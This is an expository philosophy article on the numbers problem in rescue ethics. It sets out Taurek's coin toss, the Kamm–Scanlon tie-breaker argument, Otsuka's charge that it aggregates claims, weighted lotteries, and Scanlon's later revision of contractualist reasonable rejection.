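# The Kamm–Scanlon tie-breaker argument for saving the greater number

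## The choice between one life and two, and why it is hard for contractualism

The numbers problem in moral philosophy is whether a rescuer who cannot save everyone must save the larger group when each person would suffer the same harm and, if so, why. Most people believe that someone who can save either one stranger or two others from death must save the two. The obvious explanation is that two deaths are worse than one. The Kamm–Scanlon tie-breaker argument is an attempt to explain this duty without adding one person's loss to another's. Frances Kamm offered it in the first volume of *Morality, Mortality* (1993), and T. M. Scanlon in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998).

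Suppose that three strangers, A, B and C, will die without a medicine. A needs the whole supply, while B and C need only half each, so a rescuer can save either A alone or B and C together. Doggett (2009), in *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon’s Arguments Against Taurek*, adds details to such a case so that the two sides differ only in number. Each of the three would lose about thirty years of good life, and friends and family would miss each of them equally. The rescuer has no special tie to any of them, has no personal use for the medicine and can easily hand it out. If A were the rescuer's daughter, or if C were about to discover a cure for a disease, the case would no longer test whether numbers matter in themselves.

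Someone can doubt the duty to save B and C without doubting duties of rescue in general. Otsuka, in *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number*, describes a "numbers skeptic" who agrees that a rescuer must save one person rather than nobody, and must save A and B rather than A alone where possible, since nobody loses by it. The skeptic disagrees with common sense only where saving more people means abandoning someone else.

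### Taurek's coin

Taurek (1977) made this doubt famous in *Should the Numbers Count?* His example, which he took from Philippa Foot, is a choice between saving one person and saving five, but his reasoning applies equally to a choice between saving either A or both B and C.

Taurek mainly disputes the claim that it is worse for the larger group to die. He asks whom it is worse for. B's death is worse for B, and A's death is worse for A. The defender of numbers will answer that two people dying is simply worse, not worse for anyone. But Taurek thinks that anyone who calls one outcome worse in this sense must also hold that everyone ought to prefer the other. A would then be morally at fault for preferring to live, and Taurek thinks A is not at fault.

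Taurek also denies that the losses add up to anything that matters. B's death is no worse for B if C dies too, and nobody in the larger group stands to lose more than A does. Someone who can carry either one or five equally prized objects out of a fire will take the five, because together they are worth five times as much to that person. Taurek does not value people in that way. He cares about a death because of what it means to the person who dies, and no one undergoes two deaths. Similarly, he writes, when many people each have a minor headache, none of them has a migraine.

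Taurek also argues that the rescuer could permissibly give A the medicine if A were a friend. But liking someone does not usually override a duty. If B and C had contracted for the medicine in advance, the rescuer would owe it to them even if A were a friend. Taurek concludes that the rescuer has no duty to B and C even when A is a stranger. He supports the premise about friendship by supposing that A owns the medicine. A may surely take it, and Taurek holds that another person may do for A whatever A may do for A's own sake. He accepts the implication that a rescuer may save one stranger's arm and let another stranger die. Many readers who find "worse for whom?" compelling will reject that implication.

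Taurek says he would flip a coin, since he has no reason to favor either side. This gives each of the three people a one-half chance of living, which he thinks would "best express my equal concern and respect for each person." He would do the same with fifty people on one side and one on the other.

Commentators disagree about whether Taurek thinks the coin flip is obligatory. Many, including Otsuka, have read him that way. Doggett (2014), in *What Would Taurek Do?*, points out that Taurek raises the question of what one should do and then answers with what he would do. Doggett also notes that the rescuer in the friendship case saves the friend without flipping a coin. Lang and Lawlor (2016), in *Numbers Scepticism, Equal Chances and Pluralism*, likewise read Taurek as only permitting the flip. His wording favors this weaker reading, but he ends by asking whether a policy of sailing first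 to the larger group can reflect equal concern for everyone, which seems to go beyond describing what he himself would do. *Save the Five*, a later reply to Taurek, calls Taurekians "randomizing" if they require an equal chance for each side and "simple" if they permit either rescue outright. Both kinds deny that the rescuer must save B and C.

Taurek is right that nobody suffers the loss of two lives, but Lang and Lawlor deny that this discredits saving the greater number. No single person enjoys the fairness of a coin toss either, because fairness is a relation between several people's chances. Anyone who looks at those people together to see that the toss is fair can also see that one option leaves more of them alive. Lang and Lawlor compare a person who has made one promise to each of six people and can keep either five of the promises or only the sixth. That person could sensibly keep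 the five, even though nobody was promised five things. This seems to me a good objection to Taurek's argument from separate losses, though it doesn't address his argument from friendship.

### Anscombe's question

Ten years before Taurek's paper, Elizabeth Anscombe raised a related doubt in a short note called "Who is Wronged?" Taurek learned of the note only after he wrote his paper. Munoz-Dardé (2005), in *The Distribution of Numbers and the Comprehensiveness of Reasons*, quotes the note's central passage and defends Anscombe's approach.

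Anscombe imagines a doctor who has the drug in Foot's example. If the doctor gives it to nobody, every patient can complain, because the drug was there to meet human need and the doctor let it go to waste. If the doctor instead gives it to the one patient who needs all of it, Anscombe thinks none of the others can say "You owed it to me." If one patient could say that, all of them could, and the doctor cannot owe the drug to everyone when any use of it leaves somebody without. Each patient can claim only that the drug should go to someone who needs it, and it did. Anscombe then asks what injury the doctor has done if no one has a complaint.

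Munoz-Dardé finds in this reasoning a distinction between a duty to save, which a rescuer can justify to people who die, and a duty to save any particular person. Anscombe's view also allows that their number may be an intelligible reason for saving B and C, though not a conclusive one that makes any other choice wrong.

The weak point is the assumption that B and C can claim only that the medicine be used. Perhaps each of them also has a claim about how the rescuer decides who gets it. But anyone who defends the duty this way has to say what that claim is and who holds it. Scanlon has to do this too, because his theory ties this part of morality to what people can justify to one another.

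### Reasonable rejection and the single person

Scanlon's contractualism begins from the idea that we should act in ways we can justify to each person our acts affect. It applies this idea to principles, which are general rules about what anyone may or must do in a certain kind of situation. As Parfit states the theory in *Improving Scanlon’s Contractualism*, an act is wrong just when it is "disallowed by some principle that no one could reasonably reject." In other words, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject every principle that permits it.

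Almost any principle gives somebody a reason to object, so whether a person can reasonably reject one depends on how their objection compares with the objections other people would have to the alternatives. A passer-by cannot reasonably reject a rule that requires wading into a pond to save a drowning child. Following the rule may ruin the passer-by's shoes, but the child has a much stronger objection to a rule that lets the passer-by walk on.

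Scanlon limits the objections that count to personal reasons, which Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, explains as reasons that concern a person's own well-being, interest or status. They are not all about welfare, since people can also object to being demeaned or treated unfairly. Scanlon adds that whether a principle is justifiable depends only on the objections that single individuals have to it and to its rivals. Parfit named this the Individualist Restriction. B and C may each object to what a principle would do to them individually, but neither may object on behalf of the pair.

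This gives contractualism a natural method, pairwise comparison, which compares the claims of two people at a time. Underlying it is a distrust of aggregation, the combining of different people's claims. Otsuka traces this distrust to Thomas Nagel's defense of pairwise comparison and to John Rawls's complaint that utilitarians ignore the distinction between persons. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, whoever receives it.

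Scanlon's Transmitter Room case shows what the restriction is for. Equipment at a television station has fallen on Jones's arm. His hand is mashed, and he is receiving extremely painful electric shocks. To free him, the station would have to turn off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that has an hour left. His injury will not get worse if he waits. Should the station leave him there until the match is over?

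Let *p* stand for the badness of Jones's pain, *v* for the badness of one viewer's missing part of the match, and *n* for the number of viewers. A utilitarian who adds these up will leave Jones where he is whenever *n* × *v* is greater than *p*. However small *v* is, a large enough audience will make that true. Scanlon finds this conclusion unacceptable, and most people agree with him. Under the Individualist Restriction, the station compares *p* with *v* and ignores *n*. No viewer has an objection anywhere near as strong as Jones's, and the audience's total pleasure does not count because, in Scanlon's words, "there is no individual who enjoys these benefits." The restriction avoids the utilitarian conclusion, though Parfit thought it was the wrong way to do so.

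### The tie

Unfortunately for Scanlon, *n* makes no difference in the same way when lives are at stake on both sides. One principle might require the rescuer to save B and C, while another might permit the rescuer to save A alone. A objects to the requirement because A will die under it. B and C each object to the permission because they will die whenever a rescuer uses it to save A.

In a one-by-one comparison, A's objection is as strong as B's and as strong as C's. The defender of the duty would like to compare A's objection with those of B and C together, but the restriction forbids this. So the result is a tie, and would still be one with a billion people on the other side, since none of them would lose more than A.

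Thinking in terms of chances does not help. A coin toss gives each person a one-half chance of survival. A principle requiring the rescuer to save B and C lowers A's chance from one half to zero and raises B's and C's from one half to one. A loses exactly as much as B and C each gain.

To show that saving A is wrong, Scanlon needs B or C to have a reasonable objection to every principle that permits it. So far, neither has a stronger complaint than A has against the alternative, and an equally strong complaint is not enough. Contractualism therefore seems to permit the rescuer to let B and C die. *Counting People and Making People Count* (2020) takes this result seriously and questions whether common sense supports a duty to save B and C as firmly as people assume. Scanlon did not take this approach because he wanted to keep the duty.

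Scanlon cannot justify saving the greater number just by saying that two deaths are worse than one. He does not share Taurek's doubts about such judgments. He believes that outcomes can be better or worse impersonally, and that we can have strong reasons to prevent bad ones, such as the suffering of animals. But he also holds that "impersonal values are not themselves grounds for reasonable rejection." His formula is meant to describe what we owe to each other, so a reason for rejecting a principle has to reflect a kind of concern that we owe to some individual. The fact that more people die under a principle is not, as it stands, a reason of that kind. For the same reason, he cannot simply borrow Lang and Lawlor's reply to Taurek and ask which option leaves more people alive.

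Parfit urged him to give up this rule too. Parfit thought Jones could still object to his hour of pain even if the pleasure of enough viewers made that outcome better, so contractualism would not collapse into utilitarianism. That may be right, but a contractualist who took this advice would explain the duty to save B and C by the badness of the outcome, whereas contractualists had hoped to explain it by what the rescuer can justify to each person.

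Zhang points out, however, that the restriction limits the reasons for accepting a rule, not what the rule may tell people to do. A rule that tells rescuers to count heads is acceptable if individuals have good enough reasons of their own to want it. Taurek himself describes islanders who buy an evacuation ship together, without knowing where they will be when the volcano erupts. They might all agree that the ship should go first to the larger group, because that policy gives each of them the best chance of rescue. A has no such reason to agree, because A already knows that the policy means death.

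A contractualist who wants to defend a duty to save B and C must therefore find a reason that B or C has as an individual and that A cannot match. The wish to stay alive is not enough, because A has it too. The reason must also be strong enough to make it wrong to save A instead, not merely to make saving B and C a sensible choice. Kamm and Scanlon try to supply such a reason with the tie-breaker argument.

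## The complaint that an additional person makes no difference

Kamm and Scanlon argue that C can complain about how the rescuer decides. Suppose only A and B are in danger, and the rescuer may save either of them. Then C falls ill too, and the rescuer could save C along with B. If the rescuer may still choose A, C can protest that the rescuer is deciding exactly as if C weren't there.

Kamm made this point in her 1985 article "Equal Treatment and Equal Chances" and again in *Morality, Mortality*. She holds that treating people equally means counting each person's preference about what happens. Muñoz (2024) quotes her in *Each Counts for One* as saying that a preference has not counted if it "makes no difference in the process of deciding which state to bring about."

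Kamm is a deontologist, so she thinks an act can be wrong even when it has the best results. She is not a contractualist, and her argument appeals directly to equal treatment. Otsuka and Zhang both note how heavily Scanlon draws on her. In *What We Owe to Each Other*, he turned her point into an objection that C could raise against a principle, as a contractualist argument requires.

### The argument in full

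With Scanlon's wording (pages 232–234 of his book) as the main guide, the argument goes like this:

1. If one person is in danger and the rescuer can easily help, the rescuer must help. So any principle that nobody can reasonably reject must recognize each person's need as a positive reason to save that person.
2. If the rescuer can save either A or B but not both, the two reasons balance, and the rescuer may save either.
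3. C stands to lose as much as A or B. An acceptable principle must therefore give C's life the same significance as theirs, so that C's presence makes a difference.
4. Under a principle that permits saving A instead of B and C, C's presence makes no difference.
5. C can therefore reasonably reject any such principle.
6. The difference that C's claim should make is to break the tie between A's claim and B's.
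7. A cannot reasonably object to this, because the rescuer has already given A's claim its full weight.
8. So the rescuer must save B and C.

The argument's first step (premises 3 to 5) is the complaint that C makes no difference, and its second (premises 6 and 7) is the tie-breaker. Critics dispute whether C's claim can break a tie without being combined with B's, but the first step also has difficulties.

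C's complaint at least respects the Individualist Restriction, because C makes it on C's own behalf and says nothing about the pair. *Saving the Greatest Number* (Brooks 2002) quotes Scanlon as insisting that he considered only objections "from the standpoints of the individuals involved." Scanlon says that "either member of the larger group" could complain, since someone who sets A's claim against C's will regard B as the additional person.

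Doggett explains the complaint with three cases. When only A needs the medicine, the rescuer must save A. When B needs it too, and there isn't enough for both, the rescuer must save one of them but may choose B. (Kamm thinks the rescuer must flip a coin here, while Scanlon thinks the rescuer may simply pick.) When C also needs the medicine and can share it with B, the rescuer on Taurek's view must still save one side and may still choose either. A's need creates a duty to save A, and B's need allows the rescuer to save B instead, but C's need seems to change nothing about what the rescuer must or may do.

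### Ways of making a difference

Doggett replies that C does affect what the rescuer may do. The rescuer may now save C, and must save C if he saves B. It would be wrong to give B half of the medicine and throw away the rest. Doggett imagines the three people on islands, with A on one and B and C on the other. C's presence does not affect which island the rescuer may sail to, but unlike the sand on the beach, it affects who has to go into the boat.

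Doggett agrees that a principle isn't fair just because each person makes some difference. If the rescuer could save A or B and then only had to give C a cookie, C would make a difference, but a much smaller one than A and B. A fair principle lets people in the same position make the same sort of difference. Doggett thinks Taurek's view passes this test, because the rescuer may save any of the three and must also save anyone who can be saved along with that person.

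Otsuka defended Taurek in a similar way. In *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one* (2000), he says that a follower of Taurek can give each person's life "equal and positive weight." In *Saving lives, moral theory, and the claims of individuals* (2006), he argues that on this view each person makes some difference.

A numbers skeptic who follows Taurek needs a reason for saving C along with B that isn't just a preference for larger numbers. The skeptic already has one, because saving C too makes nobody worse off. Otsuka tests this reason with a case in which a rescuer has a drug that can save any one of A, B and C. The rescuer then finds an herb that makes the drug strong enough for two, and so must save two of them. If the only pair the rescuer can save is B and C, however, the skeptic says that the rescuer may save A alone. Otsuka finds no contradiction in this, though it seems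 odd that taking away options should make saving A alone permissible. When the other pairs were available, saving A alone was wrong only because the rescuer could have saved someone else with A without making anyone worse off.

Scanlon could answer that a share of the medicine once the rescuer has chosen B is the wrong kind of difference, because it gives the rescuer no reason to choose C's side. C wants such a reason, and Scanlon does say that C's presence should count "in favor of saving that group."

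However, under a duty to save the greater number, some people also have no effect on which side is saved. If D joins B and C, the rescuer must save the larger group, as before. Adams (2020), in *The Disrespectfulness of Weighted Survival Lotteries*, imagines one person against three and then adds someone to the smaller side. The rescuer must still save the three, and the newcomer dies without having affected the decision. Saunders (2009), in *A Defence of Weighted Lotteries in Life Saving Cases*, takes this newcomer's complaint more seriously than D's, because D at least survives. A could make the same complaint in the original example, since the rescuer would have had to save B and C even if A had never been in danger.

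Very large groups raise a related problem. Zhang points out that people in the larger group seem to have stronger claims to rescue as the difference in numbers grows. Yet if the rescuer may save A instead of a billion others, each of the billion has only the complaint that C has when the others are just B and C.

Perhaps a person can make a difference without changing the actual decision. If C had been absent, A would have made a difference because A's claim would have tied with B's, and D would have made a difference by breaking that tie. But Saunders and Doggett both recognize that Taurek can use the same defense. If B had been absent, C's presence would have given the rescuer an alternative to saving A.

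The one remaining difference between the two views is that, under a duty to save the greater number, adding a person to one of two equal groups determines which group the rescuer must save, whereas on Taurek's view it does not. The complaint therefore amounts to the demand that C be able to break a tie, which is much more specific than the demand that C make some difference.

### Whether equality requires the power to break ties

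Muñoz asks whether treating people equally requires giving them this power. He first notes that Kamm cannot want every preference to affect every decision. If David is stranded in the north and Elise and fifty others are stranded in the south, Kamm would send the rescuers south, and she would still do so if Elise were in the north with David. So her point must be about cases that start from a tie.

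Muñoz then uses two conditions from social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual preferences into a collective decision:

- **Anonymity:** Changing only who has which preferences cannot change what the group prefers.
- **Positive Responsiveness:** If the group is indifferent between two options, and one voter then shifts toward one of them while everyone else's preferences stay the same, the group will prefer that option.

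Both conditions come from the work of Kenneth May, who in 1952 used them, along with two others, to characterize majority rule.

Suppose A, B and C vote on whom the rescuer should save. A votes to save A, while B and C vote to save B and C. Under majority rule, B and C win by two votes to one. If A and B traded votes, the result would still be two to one for saving B and C. Majority rule depends only on how many votes each side has, so it satisfies Anonymity.

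It also satisfies Positive Responsiveness. Suppose C is healthy and has no preference between saving A and saving B. A and B each cast one vote, so the result is a tie. If C then falls ill and comes to prefer B's side, that side wins.

Under unanimity rule, one option beats another only if every voter prefers it. This rule satisfies Anonymity too, because any voter can block a result. But it doesn't satisfy Positive Responsiveness. While C is healthy, A and B disagree, so neither side wins. When C falls ill and joins B, A still disagrees, so there is still no winner. Taurek's view works the same way, since no number of people on B's side can create a duty to let A die.

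Besides unanimity rule, a two-thirds rule is another example. Suppose that an option needs two thirds of the votes to win, and that five voters are split two to three. If one of the three changes sides, the split is three to two and there is still no winner. If two of them change sides, the split is four to one and the option with four votes wins. Each vote counts equally, although a single vote can't break the tie.

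Muñoz concludes that treating people equally requires Anonymity but not Positive Responsiveness. He adds that unanimity rule gives each person the power to turn a defeat into a tie by changing sides. On Taurek's view A has a similar power, because A's need is enough to remove the duty to save the other group, however large. Anyone who thinks equality favors majority rule would have to explain why the power to break ties matters more than the power to create them.

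This is a serious problem for the first step of Scanlon's argument. C was supposed to reject Taurek's principle because it gives C's life less significance than other people's. But if A and C traded places, the principle would apply to each of them as it now applies to the other.

C could still say that a further life in danger should break a tie, even if equality doesn't require it. Muñoz himself finds this plausible. But in a choice between A and the pair, saying that C should break the tie just means that the rescuer must save the pair. As Doggett says of a similar response, this endorses the duty without arguing for it.

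### The weighted lottery

Even if C is entitled to influence which side the rescuer saves, it doesn't follow that the rescuer must save B and C. The rescuer could hold a weighted lottery, giving A a one-third chance of survival and B and C a two-thirds chance. Zhang raises this objection to Scanlon and credits it to David Wasserman and Alan Strudler, among others.

In 2004 Jens Timmermann proposed a procedure with the same chances, which he called the individualist lottery. In his description, quoted in *Save the Five*, the rescuer spins a wheel with three equal sectors, one for each person. If the wheel lands on A, the rescuer saves A. If it lands on B or C, the rescuer goes to save that person and then has a duty to save the other as well. Each person has an equal chance of winning, but B and C are each also saved if the other wins. The rescuer never needs to count the people in each group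 or treat any one of them as the tie-breaker.

The following table shows what happens as more people need help. D joins B and C, and then E joins A.

| Who is in danger | Duty to save the greater number | Coin toss | Weighted lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | May save either | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| A against B and C | Must save B and C | 1/2 for each side | 1/3 for A, 2/3 for B and C |
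| A against B, C and D | Must save B, C and D | 1/2 for each side | 1/4 for A, 3/4 for the others |
| A and E against B, C and D | Must save B, C and D | 1/2 for each side | 2/5 for A and E, 3/5 for the others |

Only the weighted lottery changes the odds with every additional person. Saunders proves that it always does so. If *k* of the *n* people in danger are on one side, that side has a *k*/*n* chance of being saved. Adding one person to that side raises its chance to (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1), which is larger whenever *n* is greater than *k*, that is, whenever there is anyone on the other side. Saunders argues that if Scanlon rejects the coin toss because C makes no difference to it, he has the same reason to prefer a weighted lottery to a duty to save the greater number.

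Adams objects that weighted lotteries can also fail to respect people equally. In his example, John sees one person on one rock and two on another. He holds a weighted lottery, and the single person wins. John then notices a third person on the second rock and holds a new lottery, which the group of three wins. Finally, he notices one more person on each rock, so the groups now contain two and four people.

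The first lottery had the right odds after all, since two is a third of six. Adams thinks a defender of weighted lotteries should therefore respect its result and send John back to the first rock. But John was on his way to the second rock, and all that has changed is that he has found one more person on each side. Adams argues that if the two newcomers matter equally, they can't reverse what John must do.

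The objection works only if the proportions are all that matter in a lottery. Timmermann wants each individual to have a chance of winning, so his rescuer would spin the wheel again after finding someone who had been left out. Adams allows that new arrivals might call for a new lottery. His example therefore gives Scanlon no reason to reject the individualist lottery.

### Scanlon's reply to the lottery

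Scanlon accepts that a weighted lottery takes everyone's presence into account, but he still thinks the rescuer should save B and C without one. He argues that if C's need is a strong reason to save C, then acting on that reason is not unfair to A, because the importance of saving A "has been fully taken into account." He therefore sees no reason to "reshuffle the moral deck" with a lottery of any kind.

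Doggett takes Scanlon to mean that C's need is a reason to save C, rather than a reason to decide C's fate in a particular way. This has some force, since nobody needs a chance of receiving medicine except as a means to receiving it. Saunders discusses a similar objection from Iwao Hirose, who imagines two hungry people and two loaves of bread. Tossing a coin for both loaves would give each person an equal chance, but it would be fairer to give each of them a loaf. Saunders replies that chances become important when people can't divide what they need. The rescuer can't divide survival among A and the other two, but can give each of them a chance of it.

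Saunders also suggests that Scanlon's metaphor contains a hidden assumption. People reshuffle a deck only if someone has already shuffled it, so Scanlon may be supposing that chance has decided who is in which group. Imagine that a ship carrying five people breaks up, and that four of them, at random, reach a lifeboat. If rescuers always save the larger group, each person has an 80 percent chance of survival before the accident. With a weighted lottery, the chance falls to 68 percent:

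(4/5 × 4/5) + (1/5 × 1/5) = 17/25

Like Taurek's islanders, all five would have reason to prefer that rescuers save the larger group. Saunders contrasts this case with that of a fisherman who always goes to sea alone, in waters where the other four always sail together. No earlier shuffle gave the fisherman a chance of being in the larger group. Scanlon could answer that people choose principles for many kinds of emergency, and that the fisherman may be in the larger group when a building catches fire. But that argument would rest on everyone's long-term prospects and no longer on C's complaint.

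Without this assumption, Scanlon's reply depends on the second step of his argument. A's claim has had its full effect only if B's claim balances it and C's claim then settles the matter. Timmermann rejects this step and says that in his lottery no one's claim is ever "balanced off or discounted." On his view, A's claim still supports giving A a chance, even when B and C have equally strong competing claims. Scanlon cannot answer him by repeating that C must make a difference, because C already makes one in the lottery.

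The argument therefore depends mainly on the second step. If C's claim breaks the tie, the rescuer must save B and C, and both Taurek's view and the weighted lottery are mistaken. Otherwise, the complaint that C makes no difference could at most support a lottery in which A still has a chance.

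## Balancing claims, and Otsuka's charge that they are being combined

In the tie-breaker step, A's and B's claims balance each other, but nothing balances C's. Doggett quotes Scanlon as writing that C's need "must at least have the power to break this tie." He also quotes Kamm, who matches each person on one side with one person on the other and says that anyone left unmatched in the larger group will "help to determine that the larger group should be saved."

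Kamm's matching works for groups of any size. Scanlon's idea of a tie is harder to extend to larger groups, and Munoz-Dardé reports that Scanlon raised this worry himself in correspondence. To see three people against two as a tie plus one more person, the rescuer must already have judged that two claims equal two others, which looks like aggregation.

### Otsuka's objection

Otsuka argued in 2000 that the tie-breaker argument aggregates claims even when there is one person against two. Taken alone, C's claim only ties with A's. It tips the scale only if the rescuer considers it "in combination with B's claim" (quoted in Brooks). Otsuka concludes that C makes an "appeal to the claim of a group of individuals," which the Individualist Restriction forbids.

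If B recovered before the rescuer arrived, only A and C would need saving, and C's claim would not settle whom to save. So although C complains only on C's own behalf, the complaint succeeds only because B is also in danger.

Otsuka's charge is a more serious problem for Scanlon than for Kamm. Kamm is not a contractualist, so she can count B's and C's claims together as long as she treats each as a separate person's claim. Scanlon cannot do this because he presented the ban on combining claims as part of what makes contractualism a clear alternative to utilitarianism.

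Brooks agrees with Otsuka that the argument combines claims but denies that this makes it consequentialist. If the rescue were dangerous, for example, the rescuer's own claim to stay alive would count, and there might be no duty to save anyone. He thinks most consequentialists would care only about how many people survived. The difference is real, but it doesn't help Scanlon, who needs an argument that respects his own restriction on combining claims.

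### What happens to a balanced claim

Rahul Kumar replied to Otsuka in 2001 that B does not benefit from any combined claim. B is simply lucky to be with C. Suikkanen (2004), in *What We Owe to Many*, defends this reply. A's and B's claims neutralize each other, so C's is the only claim that still bears on the decision, and the rescuer must save C. Once the rescuer sets out to do so, B must be saved too, because B is in the same place. Nobody has added B's claim to C's. (Suikkanen rejects the tie-breaker argument anyway, because he thinks A has a weaker complaint about a coin toss than about certain death.)

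Doggett finds the idea of neutralized claims very odd. If equal claims always neutralized each other, a rescuer who could save only A or B would have no reason to save either. A defender of Kumar's reply must therefore say that A's claim neutralizes B's only when someone else is also in danger, and would then need to explain why C's illness removes the reason to save B.

Kamm wrote of claims "canceling" in 1985 and later called the metaphor misleading. Steuwer, in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*, recounts this change and proposes that a balanced claim loses only some of its force. It can no longer settle whom the rescuer must save, but it still counts. This explains why a rescuer who faces A and B must still save one of them.

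Steuwer compares balancing to finding the larger of two sets without counting. A host who cannot count can still find out whether there are more guests than chairs by asking everyone to sit down and seeing whether anyone is left standing. Similarly, the rescuer can pair A with B and see that C has no partner, without totaling the claims on either side.

Balancing claims does not require adding them. But pairing people off always favors the larger group, just as counting does, and C is left unpaired only because B is already paired. If the Individualist Restriction forbids B's claim from helping C's in any way, pairing violates it as much as adding would.

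Doggett also considers whether balancing could be a procedure the rescuer must follow, like tossing a coin. The rescuer would compare A's claim with B's, set both aside and then turn to C's. Doctors who must choose between larger and smaller groups don't deliberate like this, and it is hard to believe that they all act wrongly. If the procedure is just counting, a rescuer who already knows the numbers doesn't need it. And unlike a coin toss, balancing gives A no chance of being saved, since its result is certain from the start. These objections seem right, but Kamm and Scanlon can avoid them by treating balancing as an explanation of why the rescuer must save B and C, however the rescuer deliberates.

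Doggett thinks the most natural explanation is that the reasons to save B and C add up to a stronger reason than the reason to save A, which is what Otsuka accused Kamm and Scanlon of saying. A follower of Taurek would deny that the reasons add up in this way. They can agree that there are more reasons to save B and C but hold that the reason to save A is as strong as any number of similar reasons. The idea of a balance does not show that this is mistaken.

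### Comparing outcomes instead

Kamm also argues by comparing how bad the outcomes are. A's death alone is as bad as B's death alone, and the deaths of both B and C are worse than B's death alone. She then substitutes A's death for B's and infers that the deaths of both B and C are worse than A's death alone.

Iwao Hirose defended a version of this argument in 2001 as a way of favoring the greater number without combining claims. As Brooks reports, he compares three outcomes:

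- **X:** A lives, while B and C die.
- **Y:** B lives, while A and C die.
- **Z:** B and C live, while A dies.

X and Y differ only in who survives, so an impartial judge should rank them equally. Z is better than Y by the Pareto principle, because it is better for C and worse for nobody. Since X is as good as Y and Z is better than Y, Hirose can conclude, without adding C's life to B's, that Z is better than X.

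Brooks answers that Y is impossible, because the rescuer cannot save B without being able to save C. The rescuer has to choose between X and Z, and Z is worse than X for A, so the Pareto principle doesn't apply. Brooks concludes that only B's and C's combined claims can favor Z.

However, people can judge how good an outcome is even if they cannot bring it about. A better objection is that X and Y might not be exactly equal in value. Someone might think that neither is better than the other without thinking they are equal, just as someone might rank neither of two careers above the other, and still not do so if one came with a small raise. In that case, Z could be better than Y without being better than X.

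Hirose's argument also doesn't help Scanlon, whose theory doesn't count impersonal values as grounds for rejecting a principle. Even Kamm had doubts about relying on the ranking. According to Brooks, she recognized that a rescuer who acts on it still puts some people ahead of others with equal claims.

### A reason without a duty

If the tie stands, a contractualist could say that the rescuer has a reason to save B and C but does nothing wrong by saving A. Munoz-Dardé defends this view with her distinction between intelligible and conclusive reasons. Someone who wants a peach and has no reason not to eat it can still leave it in the bowl without being irrational. So even if C's presence gives the rescuer a reason that nothing on A's side matches, it doesn't follow that the rescuer must act on it.

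She thinks the only conclusive reason in the case is that people need the medicine. That reason requires the rescuer to save somebody, and it applies to both sides. Adding another instance of it changes nothing, because "reasons do not become conclusive by juxtaposition." She is also unconvinced that the rescuer has a duty to toss a coin. She rejects Taurek's statement that the numbers should not count for any of us, since a person who saves B and C because there are two of them has acted for a perfectly good reason.

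It is much harder to believe that a rescuer may save one person instead of a billion. Munoz-Dardé shares this reaction but doubts that it comes from the numbers. She imagines a society that could spend the same resources either on prolonging one child's life or on stopping a disease that would kill a billion people. Resources are always scarce, so there is a limit to how much anyone can claim from society, even to stay alive. This may explain why it is wrong to spend so much on one child, but it doesn't explain the duty of someone with a boat who can sail to either of two islands, because the person who is alone asks for no more than the others do.

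### Scanlon's revision

In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, presented at New York University in October 2025, Scanlon accepts Otsuka's point. He agrees that his earlier argument never identified an individual with a sufficient personal reason to reject a principle that permits saving A. He no longer regards C's complaint about making no difference as a further personal reason, and now thinks it reveals a mistake in how he had been testing principles.

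Scanlon's mistake was to interpret reasonable rejection in what he calls a "strictly bilateral" way, comparing one person's reason for rejecting a principle with only the strongest reason on the other side. When he wrote *What We Owe to Each Other*, he thought the problem was that contractualism conflicted with common sense about rescue. He now thinks the bilateral test also conflicts with contractualism itself, which requires principles that people can justify by taking everyone's reasons into account.

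He believes the same test made several other views attractive, including Anscombe's, Taurek's and the view that the rescuer must toss a coin. He adds a "hybrid" view, which he attributes to Munoz-Dardé, that the rescuer ought to save the larger group because this does the most good, although saving A would wrong nobody. (Her own 2005 paper is more cautious, since she denies there that the rescuer must save the larger group.)

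Scanlon keeps the rule that only a single individual's personal reason can be a ground for rejecting a principle, but he changes how to decide whether that reason is sufficient. The person has to consider the burdens that rejecting the principle would impose, including those on everyone else.

These effects can add up because a person's different reasons for acting often do. Scanlon imagines a father who wants to stay at work and revise a paper. His wife would like help with a project, and his daughter would like him to listen to her music practice. Either reason alone might not be enough to send him home, but together they might be.

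In the original example, A would like to reject a principle that permits the rescuer to save B and C. B's and C's reasons to want to live both count against rejecting it. A's reason and B's balance, and C's remains, so A would be unreasonable to reject the principle. This proves only that the rescuer may save B and C, which Taurek never denied.

To establish a duty, Scanlon also has to show that someone in the larger group can reject a principle that permits saving the smaller group. He uses a different case, in which A, B and C are on one rock and W, X, Y and Z are on another. Suppose W wants to reject a principle that lets the rescuer save A, B and C. W's reason counterbalances A's, but B's and C's reasons remain. W cannot add the reasons of X, Y and Z to the case for rejection, because they are not W's personal reasons. It therefore seems that W must accept the principle.

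Reasons against rejecting a principle add up, because the person who wants to reject it has to consider all of them, but reasons for rejecting it do not, because they belong to different people. Scanlon calls this a surprising asymmetry. Without a further argument, contractualism would allow the rescuer to save the four but would not require it.

His solution is to count X, Y and Z when considering the consequences of W's rejection. If W rejects the principle, A, B and C will die, but X, Y and Z will live. The reasons of X, Y and Z counterbalance those of A, B and C, which leaves W's own reason unopposed. W can therefore reject the principle, and by the same reasoning so can X, Y and Z.

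The following table applies this method to both cases and adds one with equal groups.

| Who is in danger | Who wants to reject a principle | What it permits | Opposing reasons | Companions' reasons | Can this person reject it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B and C | A | Saving B and C | 2 | 0 | No: 2 remain against A's 1 |
| A against B and C | B | Saving A | 1 | 1 | Yes: none remain |
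| A, B and C against W, X, Y and Z | A | Saving the four | 4 | 2 | No: 2 remain against A's 1 |
| A, B and C against W, X, Y and Z | W | Saving the three | 3 | 3 | Yes: none remain |
| A, B and C against W, X and Y | W | Saving A, B and C | 3 | 2 | No: 1 remains against W's 1 |

In general, suppose that a person belongs to a group of *k* people and that *m* people are on the other side. The person has *k* − 1 companions, who can counterbalance that many of the *m* opposing reasons. Rejection is reasonable if what remains is less than the person's own single reason:

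*m* − (*k* − 1) < 1, which is the same as *k* > *m*.

So a person can reject a principle that permits saving the other group exactly when the person's own group is larger.

### Whether this is aggregation by another route

The formula gives the same answer as counting heads, and Scanlon does not deny that his new method involves aggregation. He says it was a mistake to bar interpersonal aggregation altogether, and that the adding now happens among the reasons one person has to consider, where it should be uncontroversial.

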